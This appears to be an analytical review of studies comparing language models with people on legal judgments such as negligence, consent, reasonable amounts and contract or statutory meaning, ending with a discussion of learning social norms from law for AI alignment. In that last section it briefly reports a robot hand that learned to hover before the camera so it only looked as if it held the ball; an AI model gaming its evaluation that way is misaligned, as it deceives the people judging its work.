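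Kevin Tobia tested how people use the word "reasonable." He asked some participants for the average amount of something, such as the interest rate on a loan or the days taken to accept a contract. He asked others for the ideal amount, and others for the reasonable amount. The reasonable amounts fell between the average and the ideal ones. Tobia concludes that reasonableness is partly statistical and partly prescriptive, and that the law should treat it that way. His survey supports the first claim better than the second, since how people use a word does not settle what courts should require. It doesn't fully establish the first claim either, because the group's answers would also fall in between if half of the participants took "reasonable" to mean average and the other half took it to mean ideal.

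### What moved Jaeger's mock jurors

Jaeger recruited 99 people in the United States online to act as jurors in four invented cases. In one, a man burned in a car accident sues a transport company that had decided against trucks with reinforced sides, which would have prevented the injury. Jaeger varied the share of those in the company's position who would have bought the trucks (10% or 90%) and how much more the trucks cost than the ones the company bought ($25,000 or $75,000). The expected saving to society was $50,000, so only the cheaper trucks were worth their cost under Hand's formula. Each participant saw all four combinations, each in a different case.

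Participants gave a verdict and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 10. Jaeger combined the two into one score from 0 to 21. A verdict of "not negligent" scored 10 minus the confidence rating, and "negligent" scored 11 plus the rating.

The average score was 10.3 when few others would have taken the precaution and 15.3 when most would have, a difference of 4.98 points. The share of verdicts against the defendant rose from 49% to 77%. Whether the precaution was worth its cost changed the score by 1.1 points, which was not statistically significant.

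The experiment ranks the influence of common practice and cost on participants, but it leaves much of their judgment unexplained. Only 19 of the 99 gave verdicts that exactly matched whether the precaution was common, and five gave verdicts that matched whether it was worth its cost. When the precaution was both rare and not worth its cost, 42% still found the defendant negligent.

The ranking could also depend on how far Jaeger moved each fact. A change from 10% to 90% covers most of the possible range, while the cost varied only from half the benefit to one and a half times the benefit. Jaeger answers that participants could not have compared these ratios in their first case, where he found the same pattern. That reply is incomplete, because a juror who sees a single case can still tell that 90% is an overwhelming majority and that $75,000 is fairly close to $50,000. Jaeger ran a second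 experiment to address the objection, and cost again had no effect.

### Repeating the experiment with models

Arbel repeated Jaeger's experiment with seven models, including GPT-5 Chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. In one run, he assigned the model a persona in each new session, such as Mary Alvarez, a 61-year-old Hispanic homeowner with a high school education who leans Democratic. In a second run, he used no personas. With 99 personas and four cases, he planned 5,544 answers across both runs, and all but 15 were usable.

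He compares shifts in scores rather than the scores themselves, because a 6 from a model may not mean the same as a 6 from a person. The table shows how far each change moved the negligence score.

| Change in the facts | People | Models with personas | Models without personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most others would take the precaution | 4.98 | 9.71 | 8.50 |
| The precaution is worth its cost | 1.1 | 4.41 | 6.75 |
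| Ratio of the two effects | 4.5 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

When the models were given personas, common practice mattered more than cost for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro. Arbel argues that the models must have learned this from how people talk about carelessness, because legal textbooks emphasise costs and benefits.

The last column of the table weakens that argument. Without personas, as in most chatbot use, the two facts counted almost equally. Legal writing also gives common practice more weight than Arbel suggests. Jaeger notes that jury instructions usually speak of ordinary care, that following custom counts as evidence of carefulness, and that critics of Hand's formula say courts rarely apply it. A model trained only on legal texts could therefore have learned to consider what others do.

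Arbel offers two explanations for the models' greater sensitivity to cost. The models may have learned it from legal sources, or people may share it and Jaeger's sample may have been too small to detect it. The second explanation can account for only part of the gap, because the models' effect of 4.41 points is well above the 95% confidence interval for the human effect (−0.35 to 2.56). Mistral Medium, which came closest to the human results overall, had an effect of 1.69, within that interval.

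Contamination is also possible, because Jaeger published his results and the full text of his cases in 2021, and the models' training data may include both. Random assignment does not prevent a model from reproducing the published finding that common practice matters. Arbel concedes that he cannot rule out such leakage.

### Consent and hidden fees

Arbel's second replication uses a scenario from Roseanna Sommers's *Commonsense Consent*. A customer buys something mainly to earn reward points for a trip and plans to give the item to charity. In one version, the clerk tells him the product is a bicycle when it is a camera. In the other, the clerk describes the product truthfully but lies about the points. Participants rated how much the lie mattered to the customer and how fully he had consented, both on 1-to-7 scales. Arbel gave the scenario to eight models, using 202 personas.

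| Average rating | People: lie about product | People: lie about points | Models: lie about product | Models: lie about points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much the lie mattered | 5.46 | 6.31 | 5.00 | 6.41 |
| How far he consented | 3.68 | 4.72 | 2.08 | 2.42 |

People thought the lie about the points mattered more, yet also thought it left more of the customer's consent intact. The models' averages show the same odd combination, and seven of the eight models matched people on each question. Arbel calculates that coin flips would produce seven or more matches out of eight only 3.5% of the time. That calculation treats the models as independent of one another, which they are not, because their developers trained them on much the same text.

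However, people and the models gave different average ratings when the clerk lied about the points. People's average was above the scale's midpoint of 4, so they leaned towards thinking that the customer had consented, while the models' average was 2.42, close to a flat denial. A court has to decide whether there was consent, and the models disagreed with people on that question. Arbel speculates that safety training makes models reluctant to find consent in cases of deception, but his design could not test this.

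He also argues that a model repeating legal doctrine would have produced the opposite pattern, since the law generally holds that an important lie invalidates consent. But his notes cite a rule closer to the lay view, under which consent is invalid if the lie concerns the essential character of the conduct. The models could have learned the distinction from legal texts that state this rule.

The third replication concerns hidden fees. In a study by Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, a company promises a consumer that there are no fees, then charges $2.99 for each payment under a clause in the fine print. Lay people and legally trained people rated how far the consumer had consented to the fee, how fair it was and how likely a court was to enforce it. Lay people tended to think that the consumer was more firmly bound than the lawyers did. (Arbel's descriptions of the legally trained group conflict,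 so it is unclear exactly whose views it represents.)

All eight of Arbel's models rated enforcement highest, consent next and fairness lowest, as lay people did. Lawyers gave the same order, so the ranking doesn't show which group the models resemble more. Arbel also measured how far each model's three average ratings were from each group's. Five models were closer to lay people, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium were closer to the lawyers. If each model were equally likely to be closer to either group, five or more of the eight would be closer to lay people 36% of the time. The models matched lay people well on enforcement but rated the fee as significantly less fair than lay people did. Arbel writes in his introduction that the models' judgments are closer to those of ordinary consumers than to those of elite professionals, but a five-to-three split is too weak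 to support that claim.

### Why the right order is not enough

A model that ranked the two factors at random would match Jaeger's jurors half the time. The size of each effect is much harder to match by chance, and it matters whenever a case involves more than two facts.

Suppose one shop skipped a precaution that is common but not worth its cost, and another skipped one that is rare but worth its cost. On Jaeger's figures, people would rate the second shop's negligence about 3.9 points lower than the first's, and models without personas would rate it about 1.8 points lower. Now suppose the second shop had also ignored a warning, and that this raised its rating by three points among both people and models. People would still rate the first shop as more negligent, but the models would now rate the second as more negligent.

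Earlier models also exaggerated people's reactions. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight experiments on moral and legal judgment with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. The models matched people better in some experiments than in others, and GPT-4 did best overall. Even where the match was close, the models tended to overstate effects found in people, partly because their answers varied less, although the researchers had raised the temperature to increase variation. All four models are long out of date, but Arbel's negligence results show the same exaggeration in models from 2025.

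Jaeger's scale helps explain how less variation can produce a larger effect. A juror with a confidence of 8 scores 2 for "not negligent" and 19 for "negligent", so changing the verdict moves the score by 17 points. In his experiment, the share of verdicts against the defendant was 28 percentage points higher when the precaution was common. At 17 points per changed verdict, that gives a shift of 4.8, close to the actual 4.98. If the models were about as confident, their shift of 9.71 would mean a rise of about 57 percentage points in this share. People differ in how much evidence they need to change their minds, while sessions of one model are likely to change their verdicts together, so the larger effect need not mean that a typical session gave common practice more weight than a typical juror did.

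Arbel accepts that the models are better at showing what matters to people than how much it matters. He suggests that courts and regulators use them like a dictionary, as a first check on what ordinary people think. That may be enough for some purposes. For example, a regulator choosing between two fruit juice labels mainly needs to know which one misleads more people.

One of Arbel's examples would require much more of the models. In *Leonard v. PepsiCo* (1999), a judge held that no reasonable person could have taken a television advertisement as a serious offer of a fighter jet for Pepsi points. Arbel imagines a judge noting that, according to GPT-4, 68% of teenagers would have seen the advertisement as an offer. That figure is an absolute level, and his experiments show that the models get such levels wrong.

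### Twenty-five reasonable amounts

Patel and colleagues did compare levels, using 13 quantities from Tobia's survey and 12 they added. After removing extreme values, they had answers from 219 to 247 people for each "reasonable" question. The 26 models, all from 2024 or 2025, gave up to 520 answers to each. The researchers compared the two sets of answers in three ways.

| Test | What it compares | Questions with a significant difference |
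|---|---|---|
| Brown–Forsythe | How widely each group's answers spread around that group's median | 20 of 25 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | The largest gap between the groups in the share of answers up to any one value | 23 of 25 |
| Brunner–Munzel | How often a random model answer is higher than a random person's | 19 of 25 |

Models' and people's answers can have similar medians but different spreads, or the reverse. When asked how many loud events a year a football field near a quiet neighbourhood should hold, models and people were about equally likely to give the higher number, but the models' answers varied much less.

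The models often gave nearly identical answers. Almost all of them gave 24 hours as the notice a landlord owes a tenant before entering. Patel and colleagues measured spread by the distance from the median within which half of the answers fall. For the price of a permit to demonstrate in a park, this distance was $75 for people. It was zero for the models because most of their answers were exactly $50. The models' answers were closer together than people's on 13 of the 22 quantities for which the paper lists this measure, equally spread on four and more spread out on five.

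They conclude that the models sometimes treat a standard as a rule, as GPT-5 seemed to do in the accident case that Posner and Saran took from the experiments on judges. A tenant who asks several chatbots about notice will probably get "24 hours" from all of them and may assume that the law sets that number everywhere.

On some questions, the two groups' medians were far apart.

| Reasonable amount | People's median | Models' median |
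|---|---|---|
| Days the government may detain an immigrant before removal | 10 | 90 |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Months a non-compete agreement may last | 6 | 12 |
| Weeks before a criminal trial | 6 | 12 |
| Minutes for a traffic stop | 12 | 15 |

Patel and colleagues suggest that the models favour governments and companies, but their results contain exceptions. When judging what was reasonable, the models tended to give lower figures than people did for a city's fee for a permit to demonstrate, the number of data breaches at technology companies, and the cost overrun in a building contract.

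Legal knowledge could explain part of the gap on detention. US law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final removal order, and California law presumes that 24 hours' written notice from a landlord is reasonable. Patel and colleagues think the models' training data is unlikely to have contained answers to their questions, but it probably contained something close for these two. The instructions asked everyone for the "legally reasonable" quantity. A model that reproduced a statutory limit would differ from a participant who had never heard of it, even if neither favoured the government. Recall cannot be the whole explanation, because the models' answers on detention were unusually scattered. Half of them were within 60 days of the median, while half of people's answers were within eight days of theirs.

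The human answers are also limited because participants gave them quickly. They took an average of 6 minutes and 41 seconds to complete the survey, or about 16 seconds a question, whereas a jury hears evidence about one shop and one spill and then argues about it. Participants might not have chosen ten days if they had thought longer about what deportation involves.

### Whether the models track human judgment

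Patel and colleagues conclude that the models' responses generally track people's, even though 23 of the 25 distributions differ significantly. With samples this large, a gap of about 15 percentage points is significant in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, so the number of significant results alone does not show that the differences are large.

The sizes of the gaps are more informative. The median gap across the 25 questions was 35 percentage points, and only four gaps exceeded 50. The question about traffic stops had the median gap, so for some number of minutes, the share of people who gave that number or less differed from the models' share by 35 points. A second sample of people would probably have differed much less from the first.

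"Track" is a fair description of the medians on many questions, where the models gave amounts that an ordinary person might also have given, but not of the distributions. The researchers' statement that no median was "wildly divergent" is also hard to accept, since one differed by a factor of nine. Anyone who used the models in place of a survey would underestimate how much people disagree about most of these amounts, which is one of the main things a lawyer preparing for a jury needs to know.

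### Whose judgment the models resemble

A model can be close to the average person and still be closer to some groups than to others. Patel and colleagues put all 25 quantities on a common scale and compared the models' answers with those of several groups using cosine similarity, which is higher when two sets of answers are high and low on the same questions. The last column gives each difference in standard deviations.

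| Group closer to the models | Comparison group | Similarity scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | 0.702 and 0.695 | 0.10 |
| White | Non-White | 0.702 and 0.686 | 0.22 |
| Aged 45 and over | Aged 18 to 44 | 0.706 and 0.691 | 0.20 |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | Less education | 0.706 and 0.687 | 0.25 |

These differences are small. The largest is for education, and even there a simulated graduate would be closer than a simulated non-graduate to a simulated model only about 57% of the time. The figure for men and women is 53%.

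Patel and colleagues report that all four differences are highly significant, but these results are weaker evidence than they seem because the tests compared simulated respondents, not the actual participants. They created thousands of simulated respondents by drawing an answer to each question at random from everyone in a group. Simulating more respondents would make any difference look more certain without adding any real people. About a quarter of the participants in the "reasonable" survey, roughly 65 people, were not White.

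The individual questions provide little evidence that the models generally lean toward particular demographic groups. The human groups differed significantly on only three questions. More educated people gave higher figures for what a charity could reasonably pay its lawyers per hour, and men gave higher figures than women for loan interest and the price of a permit to demonstrate. The models were closer to the more educated group on lawyers' fees, and four of the six model families were closer to men on interest rates. On the permit price, the models were not reliably closer to either men or women. Patel and colleagues call their demographic findings preliminary and plan to recruit more people from the groups that were small in this sample.

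## Whether answers survive rewording and repetition

The tests described so far compare a model's answers with an outside source, such as a court's ruling or a survey. Researchers can also compare a model's answers with each other. They repeat a question, or change a legally irrelevant detail such as the order of the options or the parties' names, and count how often the answer changes. How sympathetic the defendant seemed in the war crimes appeal was such a detail.

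Like the experiments on judges, this method needs no answer key, so it suits legal standards well. If a model decides that the Nashville shop should have found the olive oil when the customer is named Anna, but not when she is named Maria, its decision depends on the name, which is a fault whichever answer is right.

Passing such a test proves little, because a model that always decided for the customer would also pass. Researchers also have to make sure that the change is irrelevant. For example, asking whether the shop "could" have found the oil, instead of whether it "should" have, changes the legal question.

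### The same question twenty times

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, by Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme, uses 500 questions based on federal appeals in which the three judges split two to one. The researchers left out very short opinions, very long ones, and cases based on state law. OpenAI's o1 condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side, and changed the names to make the case harder to recognize. The researchers counted a model as unstable on a question if even one of its 20 answers named a different winner from the rest.

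| Model | Unstable questions | Answers that matched the court's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

The share of unstable questions depends on the number of repeats. If a model gives the less common answer in 1% of runs, 20 runs have about an 18% chance of including it. On many of their unstable questions, GPT-4o and Gemini gave the same answer in nearly every run. GPT-4o's 43% therefore doesn't mean that asking again reverses its answer 43% of the time.

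Blair-Stanek and Van Durme report that GPT-4o and Claude matched the courts slightly more often than chance, and that Gemini matched them less often than chance. But they calculated the margins of error as if each model had answered 10,000 separate questions. With only 500 different questions, the margin is about four points either way, so none of the three models clearly differs from chance. Results near chance are understandable because these cases divided the judges.

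The difficulty of the cases only partly explains the instability. All three models were unstable on just 24 of the 500 questions, though that is about twice the 11 or 12 expected if each model's instability were unrelated to the others'. The companies don't publish enough for outsiders to find the cause. Their computers may add rounded numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which can change the word a model picks when the choice is close.

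A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers that the same model had given to the same question and found no unsound analysis. The answers differed in how much weight they gave each argument. One question asked the models to apply a legal standard, whether a restriction on commercial speech was "no more extensive than is necessary". Each model upheld the restriction in some runs and rejected it in others. Someone who asks only once would see a competent argument for one side, without any sign that another run might reach the opposite conclusion.

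Judges disagree with each other too, and Blair-Stanek and Van Durme did not measure how often a judge would decide the same case differently on a second reading. But courts don't accept judges deliberately leaving decisions to chance. Virginia's Supreme Court removed a judge from office after he settled a child custody case by tossing a coin.

### Asking a chatbot what "landscaping" means

The most contested use of models in this area is to interpret the words of contracts and statutes. Many American judges start from a text's ordinary meaning, which is how ordinary English speakers would understand it. To determine that meaning, they usually rely on dictionaries and their own sense of the language. In *Generative Interpretation* (2024), Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman proposed language models as a cheap additional source.

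*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) describes how Arbel and Hoffman used an OpenAI model to interpret a prenuptial agreement. The agreement measured the length of the marriage up to the day a spouse filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew the petition, and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which date counted. Arbel and Hoffman looked at the probabilities the model assigned to the next word of its answer, which were 94.72% for "second" and 0.68% for "first". They presented this as evidence of what the agreement meant in ordinary English, though they warned against taking the percentages literally.

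Judge Kevin Newsom of the federal appeals court in Atlanta used a simpler method in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024). The dispute concerned an in-ground trampoline installed by a contractor whose insurance covered his landscaping work. Newsom had a clerk ask ChatGPT what "landscaping" ordinarily means, and then whether installing such a trampoline counts. ChatGPT answered yes, as did Google's Bard. The court decided the case on other grounds, but Newsom wrote separately to suggest that judges consider using these tools. He reasoned that models can help predict how ordinary people use words because they train on an enormous range of writing.

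### Rerunning the proponents' examples

Grimmelmann and colleagues repeated these experiments with small changes. OpenAI had withdrawn the model that Arbel and Hoffman used for the prenuptial agreement, so they tried the recommended replacement. With that model, "first" was more than twice as likely as "second". The result also depended on how the model's sentence began. In "the ___ filing", "first" was twice as likely as "second", but in "the date of the ___ filing", "second" was five times as likely as "first".

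Turning the question into multiple choice didn't help. Nearly every version of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 preferred option A, whichever date it stood for. GPT-4 and GPT-4o depended less on the order but were affected by the spouses' names. They avoided committing themselves about 50% of the time with Mark and Jennie in one pair of roles, and about 80% of the time with the names swapped. (The article contradicts itself about which arrangement produced which figure.)

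When Grimmelmann and colleagues put Newsom's two questions to GPT-3.5, it answered that a trampoline is not typically landscaping. Its answer to the second question depended on chance differences in how it had worded its answer to the first. If its definition of landscaping ended the list of examples with "other features", the model was three times as likely to include the trampoline as to exclude it.

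Their last example concerns whether "flood" in an insurance policy includes floods with man-made causes. Arbel and Hoffman had used models to convert the clause and a list of causes into strings of numbers, and then measured how close these were to each other. Natural and man-made causes came out mixed together, which suggested that the word covers both. Grimmelmann and colleagues changed two settings, the point from which to measure closeness and the way of putting different models on one scale. Changing one weakened the result, changing the other made the method fail its check against unrelated words, and changing both reversed the result.

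These reruns are good evidence that a judge could have received a different answer even if nothing legally relevant had changed. They don't show how often this happens, because the critics chose a handful of examples and GPT-3.5 is long obsolete.

### Nine wordings of 138 disputes

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 138 invented insurance disputes based on real policies. An earlier survey had asked more than 1,300 Americans whether the policy covered the loss in these disputes. The researchers put each dispute to the models in nine wordings, keeping the facts and the policy the same. Some wordings reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes" or swapped options A and B. Others asked whether the policyholder was *not* covered, or whether the model disagreed with a statement about the cover.

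Models gave the same answer under all nine wordings in only 9 of 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute. Coin tosses would produce about eight. But this comparison makes the models look more random than they were. A model that always answered "yes" or "A" would split five to four on every dispute, because "yes" means "not covered" in some of the wordings. One of the smallest models split five to four on 129 of the 138 disputes.

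Most of the 15 models were small or had little training beyond predicting text. Purushothama and colleagues chose them to test Newsom's idea that training on a huge amount of text is enough to make a model a good guide to ordinary meaning. Their results count strongly against that idea, but of the 15, only GPT-4 resembles a model a judge would use.

GPT-4 usually leaned clearly one way, giving the same answer under at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. But it gave the same answer under all nine in only five. In the other 133, a party could have picked a wording that produced the answer they wanted, which critics call prompt shopping. A judge would probably be suspicious of the stranger wordings, such as asking whether the model disagrees that John is not covered, a double negative that people also find hard.

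When the researchers compared the models with the survey, GPT-4 came closest, using the plainest wording and predicting the majority view in 83% of disputes. Always answering "covered" would have scored 61%. The 83% is somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same survey to decide how high GPT-4's probability had to be to count as "covered".

One of GPT-4's misses involved a sculptor who filled an upstairs bathtub with paint. The tub cracked, and the paint damaged her walls. Her policy covered a sudden flow of water "from an internal source, such as a burst pipe or faulty appliance". Only 17% of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4 strongly favoured cover.

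Purushothama and colleagues report that Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, got similar figures from disputes that courts had decided. GPT-4 gave the same answer as most lay people on 78% of the items, and on 83% of those with a clear lay majority. Martínez is more favourable to the models because he compares them with judges, whose readings matched the lay consensus about as often. Purushothama and colleagues reply that a judge should hesitate to trust a tool that is wrong about a fifth of the time.

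The comparison with judges is fairer, since a judge without a chatbot also makes mistakes. But a model that is just as accurate as the judge helps her only if it errs in different cases and she can't get the answer she already prefers by rephrasing the question.

### How phrasing can decide a case at 80% accuracy

Suppose two models each answer 100 coverage disputes, and lawyers have written ten equally fair wordings of every question.

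| Invented model | Right under all ten wordings | Right under five of ten | Wrong under all ten | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 disputes | none | 20 disputes | 80% |
| B | 60 disputes | 40 disputes | none | 80% |

Two models can both score 80% on a benchmark of 100 disputes even if rewording the questions changes the answers of only one. Model A gives the same answer however a question is phrased, and it is wrong in 20 disputes. Model B's answer depends on the wording in 40 disputes, and it is wrong about half the time in those. If John's insurance claim over his trampoline is one of those 40, his lawyer and the insurer's lawyer can each produce a genuine transcript that supports their side, and each can truthfully tell the judge that the model is right 80% of the time.

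### Averaging, and a test with a hidden answer

Proponents accept that one answer to one prompt is not enough. A later case turned on whether a robber who points a gun at a cashier has "physically restrained" him. Newsom put his question to three models ten times each. The wording of the answers varied, but he found they had in common the idea that restraint requires physical force. Arbel and Hoffman asked about one contract in 20 different wordings and suggested comparing models from different companies.

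Averaging over wordings would help with model B. Its ten answers would split evenly in the 40 doubtful disputes, so the judge would know not to rely on it there. Averaging would not help with model A, whose errors are the same every time. The average can also change depending on which wordings someone chooses. A split in the answers does not measure disagreement among the public, since all the answers come from one model.

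In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) respond to the objection that no experiment can show whether a model's interpretation is correct, because nobody has an independent record of what a legal text means. They took real signed contracts and hid a term that the parties had negotiated, typically one about what should happen if some event occurred. They then described such an event and asked readers to predict the hidden term. Guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. Lay people were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59% of the time, and models 88% of the time. Different models with different prompts also kept giving the same answer.

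Arbel and Hoffman also rewrote parts of the contracts, and the predictions moved in the direction of the new text. This matters because a useful model's answers should change when the rewording is material, as well as stay the same when it isn't. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when it was unusual. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals and one-third from the particular contract's wording.

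The experiment answers the objection for terms that the parties wrote down. The result may not carry over to points they never considered or left open because they could not agree. The experiment also doesn't test the use that Newsom proposed, because a question such as whether a trampoline is landscaping has no hidden answer to compare with the model's.

Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, argue that even if a model could predict how ordinary people read a text, that wouldn't be enough to decide a case. If a sign bans vehicles from a park, for example, a judge can't decide whether the ban applies to an ambulance just by knowing what most people call a vehicle. The judge must also decide how much the purpose of the ban matters, which is a choice of values. This is a good reason not to let a model decide the case, but the objection applies just as much to dictionaries and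 surveys. A judge who already gives weight to ordinary usage still needs to know which source reports it most reliably.

### Whether newer models are steadier

Early evidence suggested that models that reason before answering might be more stable. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found o1 unstable on 14 of 50 questions (28%), while GPT-4o was unstable on 43% of the full set. This was despite o1's fixed temperature of 1, which should make its answers vary more. But the margin of error was 12 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, was more stable than either.

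The best evidence on a later model comes from a 2026 follow-up to the insurance study. Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider collected new survey answers and tested GPT-5 with and without reasoning. Purushothama and colleagues report that GPT-5 with reasoning gave relatively stable answers when the wording changed, although the follow-up used fewer wordings than the original nine. Its answers still agreed poorly with people's. *Speaking of Language* (2026), a review of research on how models handle questions about language, also concludes that leading commercial models are less sensitive to phrasing than small ones but still sometimes give implausible answers.

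So sensitivity to wording has probably shrunk, at least on short insurance disputes. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 20-run test on the models of 2026, so it isn't known whether they still change sides on appeals that split the judges. Greater stability could also make some mistakes harder to notice. A judge who gets the same answer from ten wordings may take it for a consensus among ordinary speakers, but Patel and colleagues found that models' answers often vary much less than people's. GPT-5 could answer a question consistently and still disagree with most of the people surveyed.

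## What legal test scores show about learning social norms from law

One proposal in AI alignment is that AI systems could learn a society's values from its law. It treats law as a written record of social norms, the shared expectations about how people ought to behave, so agreement with ordinary people matters a great deal to it.

### From law to values

*Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) makes the fullest version of the argument. It starts from the premise that nobody can list what an AI system should do in every situation. Developers instead score its behaviour in a limited number of situations and hope that what it learns carries over to others. But a system can score well without doing what the developers want. In one experiment, researchers trained a robot hand to grasp a ball while a person judged its success through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so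 that it looked as if it was holding the ball.

Precise rules don't remove the problem. Nay cites an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote software to enforce simple speed limits. On the same driving data, their programs issued significantly different numbers and types of tickets.

Legislators and people who sign contracts can't foresee every situation, so they often use standards. A contract that requires "reasonable" conduct covers events that neither party thought of, and courts have already decided many disputes about what is reasonable. Nay proposes that models learn standards from those decisions. Kaplow argued that standards take people less work to write than rules but more work to apply. Nay thinks the reverse would be true for AI, because a model would need a lot of training to learn a standard but could then apply it with little further work to situations nobody had listed.

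He prefers law to moral philosophy because philosophers have no accepted way to settle disagreements, while courts and legislatures do. He also prefers it to surveys, which go out of date and carry no authority. Legislators who misjudge public opinion can lose their jobs, so he regards a statute as something like a weighted collection of polls. A ban on using a phone while driving, for example, reflects a judgment about which risks are worth taking.

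In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), Kolt, Caputo and colleagues survey the research on this idea. One approach is for AI systems to obey the laws that would apply to a person doing the same thing, such as copyright law when building a website. Another is for a system to use lawyers' methods of interpretation when its instructions are vague. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls law and alignment "isomorphic", meaning they have the same structure and methods from one may work in the other. The paper notes that in 2001 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubted that AI could reason about law, though he allowed that this might change. His reason was that deciding whether two cases are alike requires a value judgment.

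Kolt and colleagues cite LegalBench as one sign that models are starting to have the skills that legal alignment requires. Nay interpreted the rising scores on his fiduciary duty test similarly.

But a high score supports the whole argument only if four other things are true. The model must apply the standard, not just recall cases or match phrases. It must have learned to do this from legal text. The law must agree with the social norms in question. And the model must act on the norms it can state.

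### Whether models apply the standard

Unfamiliar situations matter most here because nobody can write rules for them in advance. The evidence on how models handle them is mixed. In the bar exam's performance tests, GPT-4 mostly applied the law of an invented state correctly. In Arbel and Hoffman's experiment with hidden contract terms, models changed their predictions when the surrounding text changed, but they did much worse when the hidden term was commercially unusual.

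Nay's fiduciary duty test is inconclusive because words such as "failed" in the descriptions gave away the answers. In *Law Informs Code*, Nay acknowledges that language models often learn such accidental associations. He suggests a remedy from other researchers, changing each example just enough to reverse the correct answer.

For the olive oil spill in Nashville, for example, one version would keep the camera footage and the passing employee, and the other would have neither. A model would get credit only for answering both correctly. A program that always decided for the customer would get half of the individual cases right but none of the pairs, and random guessing would get a quarter of the pairs right. But lawyers would have to agree on both answers, so the test would leave out the close cases, where a standard is hardest to apply.

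People learn what "reasonable" means from examples, so it would be unfair to demand that models use no patterns. A model that gets new cases right by comparing them with old ones has the ability that the argument requires. The important question is how different a new case can be before this method fails. GPT-5 made no errors in the Kansas and Nebraska accident case, apparently by treating the standard as a rule, but that approach fails in cases where the rule gives the wrong answer.

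### Whether legal text taught them

Suppose a model correctly answers that a shop should clear up spilled oil quickly. It could have learned this from court opinions, staff manuals, news stories or customers' complaints. Its score would be the same in each case, so the score can't show whether the model learned the norm from law.

Researchers could separate these sources by training two models of the same size on the same amount of text. One model's text would include statutes and court opinions, and the other's would have ordinary writing in their place. Both models would then answer questions about new legal disputes and about everyday conduct that no law covers.

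| Where the model trained on legal text does better | What this would suggest |
|---|---|
| Legal disputes and everyday conduct | Legal text teaches norms that carry over to the rest of life |
| Legal disputes only | Legal text teaches law, but little about other norms |
| Neither | Ordinary writing teaches as much about both |

The comparison would be difficult to run cleanly because removing statutes and court opinions from the training data would still leave newspaper reports of trials and Reddit discussions of legal problems. Training two large models from scratch would also be expensive, and small ones might not learn enough about law or social norms to show a difference.

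Some published comparisons have part of this design. *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* compares small models from the BERT family, an older type that classifies text. One model trained for two million steps on Wikipedia, another for one million steps on Wikipedia and a further million on about 3.4 million American court decisions, and a third for two million steps on court decisions alone. Because these models trained for the same number of steps, a difference between them is easier to attribute to the legal text. But the study uses them to classify legal sentences, such as those that overrule a case, so it can't show whether legal text also teaches social norms.

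*Impacts of Continued Legal Pre-Training and IFT on LLMs' Latent Representations* (2024) compares a more recent general-purpose model, Mistral 7B, with versions called SaulLM-7B, which have the same structure but were trained further on about 30 billion tokens, mostly American, British and EU legislation and case law. The study examines how the models' internal components connect the words that express a legal concept, and doesn't test judgments about conduct. SaulLM also had more training in total, so researchers would need a third copy of Mistral, trained on 30 billion more tokens of ordinary text, to tell whether the legal content made the difference.

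*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) provides evidence that models learn moral distinctions early in training. The study uses a theory from psychology that sorts moral concerns into five kinds, such as care and fairness. It finds that models already represent the five separately after learning to predict web text, before developers train them to follow instructions. The later training only adjusts these distinctions. A model therefore doesn't need special training in law or ethics to acquire them. But web text includes legal text, so the finding doesn't show how much the law contributed.

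### Norms that no law covers

Models do well on norms that hardly any laws cover, so they can learn many norms without much help from law. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 places or occasions to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or singing in a lift. Each of 555 Americans rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then asked models to estimate the average rating for every scenario.

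GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the average ratings. Strimling and colleagues also calculated how far each model's and each participant's answers were from those averages. The models could answer in decimals and the participants could not, so the table uses the models' rounded estimates.

| Model | Average distance from the group's rating | Share of participants further away |
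|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.75 | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.88 | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.95 | 96.0% |

The comparison favours the models because they estimated the average rating, while participants gave their own. A participant who sees nothing wrong with chewing gum in class, but knows that most people do, would count as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues reply that people giving a personal rating are largely reporting what they take the shared norm to be. That is plausible for belching at a job interview but less so for behaviour people disagree about. The researchers suggest that a future study ask people to predict the average too. Until then, the results show that models predict American norms well, but not that they predict them better than nearly all Americans could.

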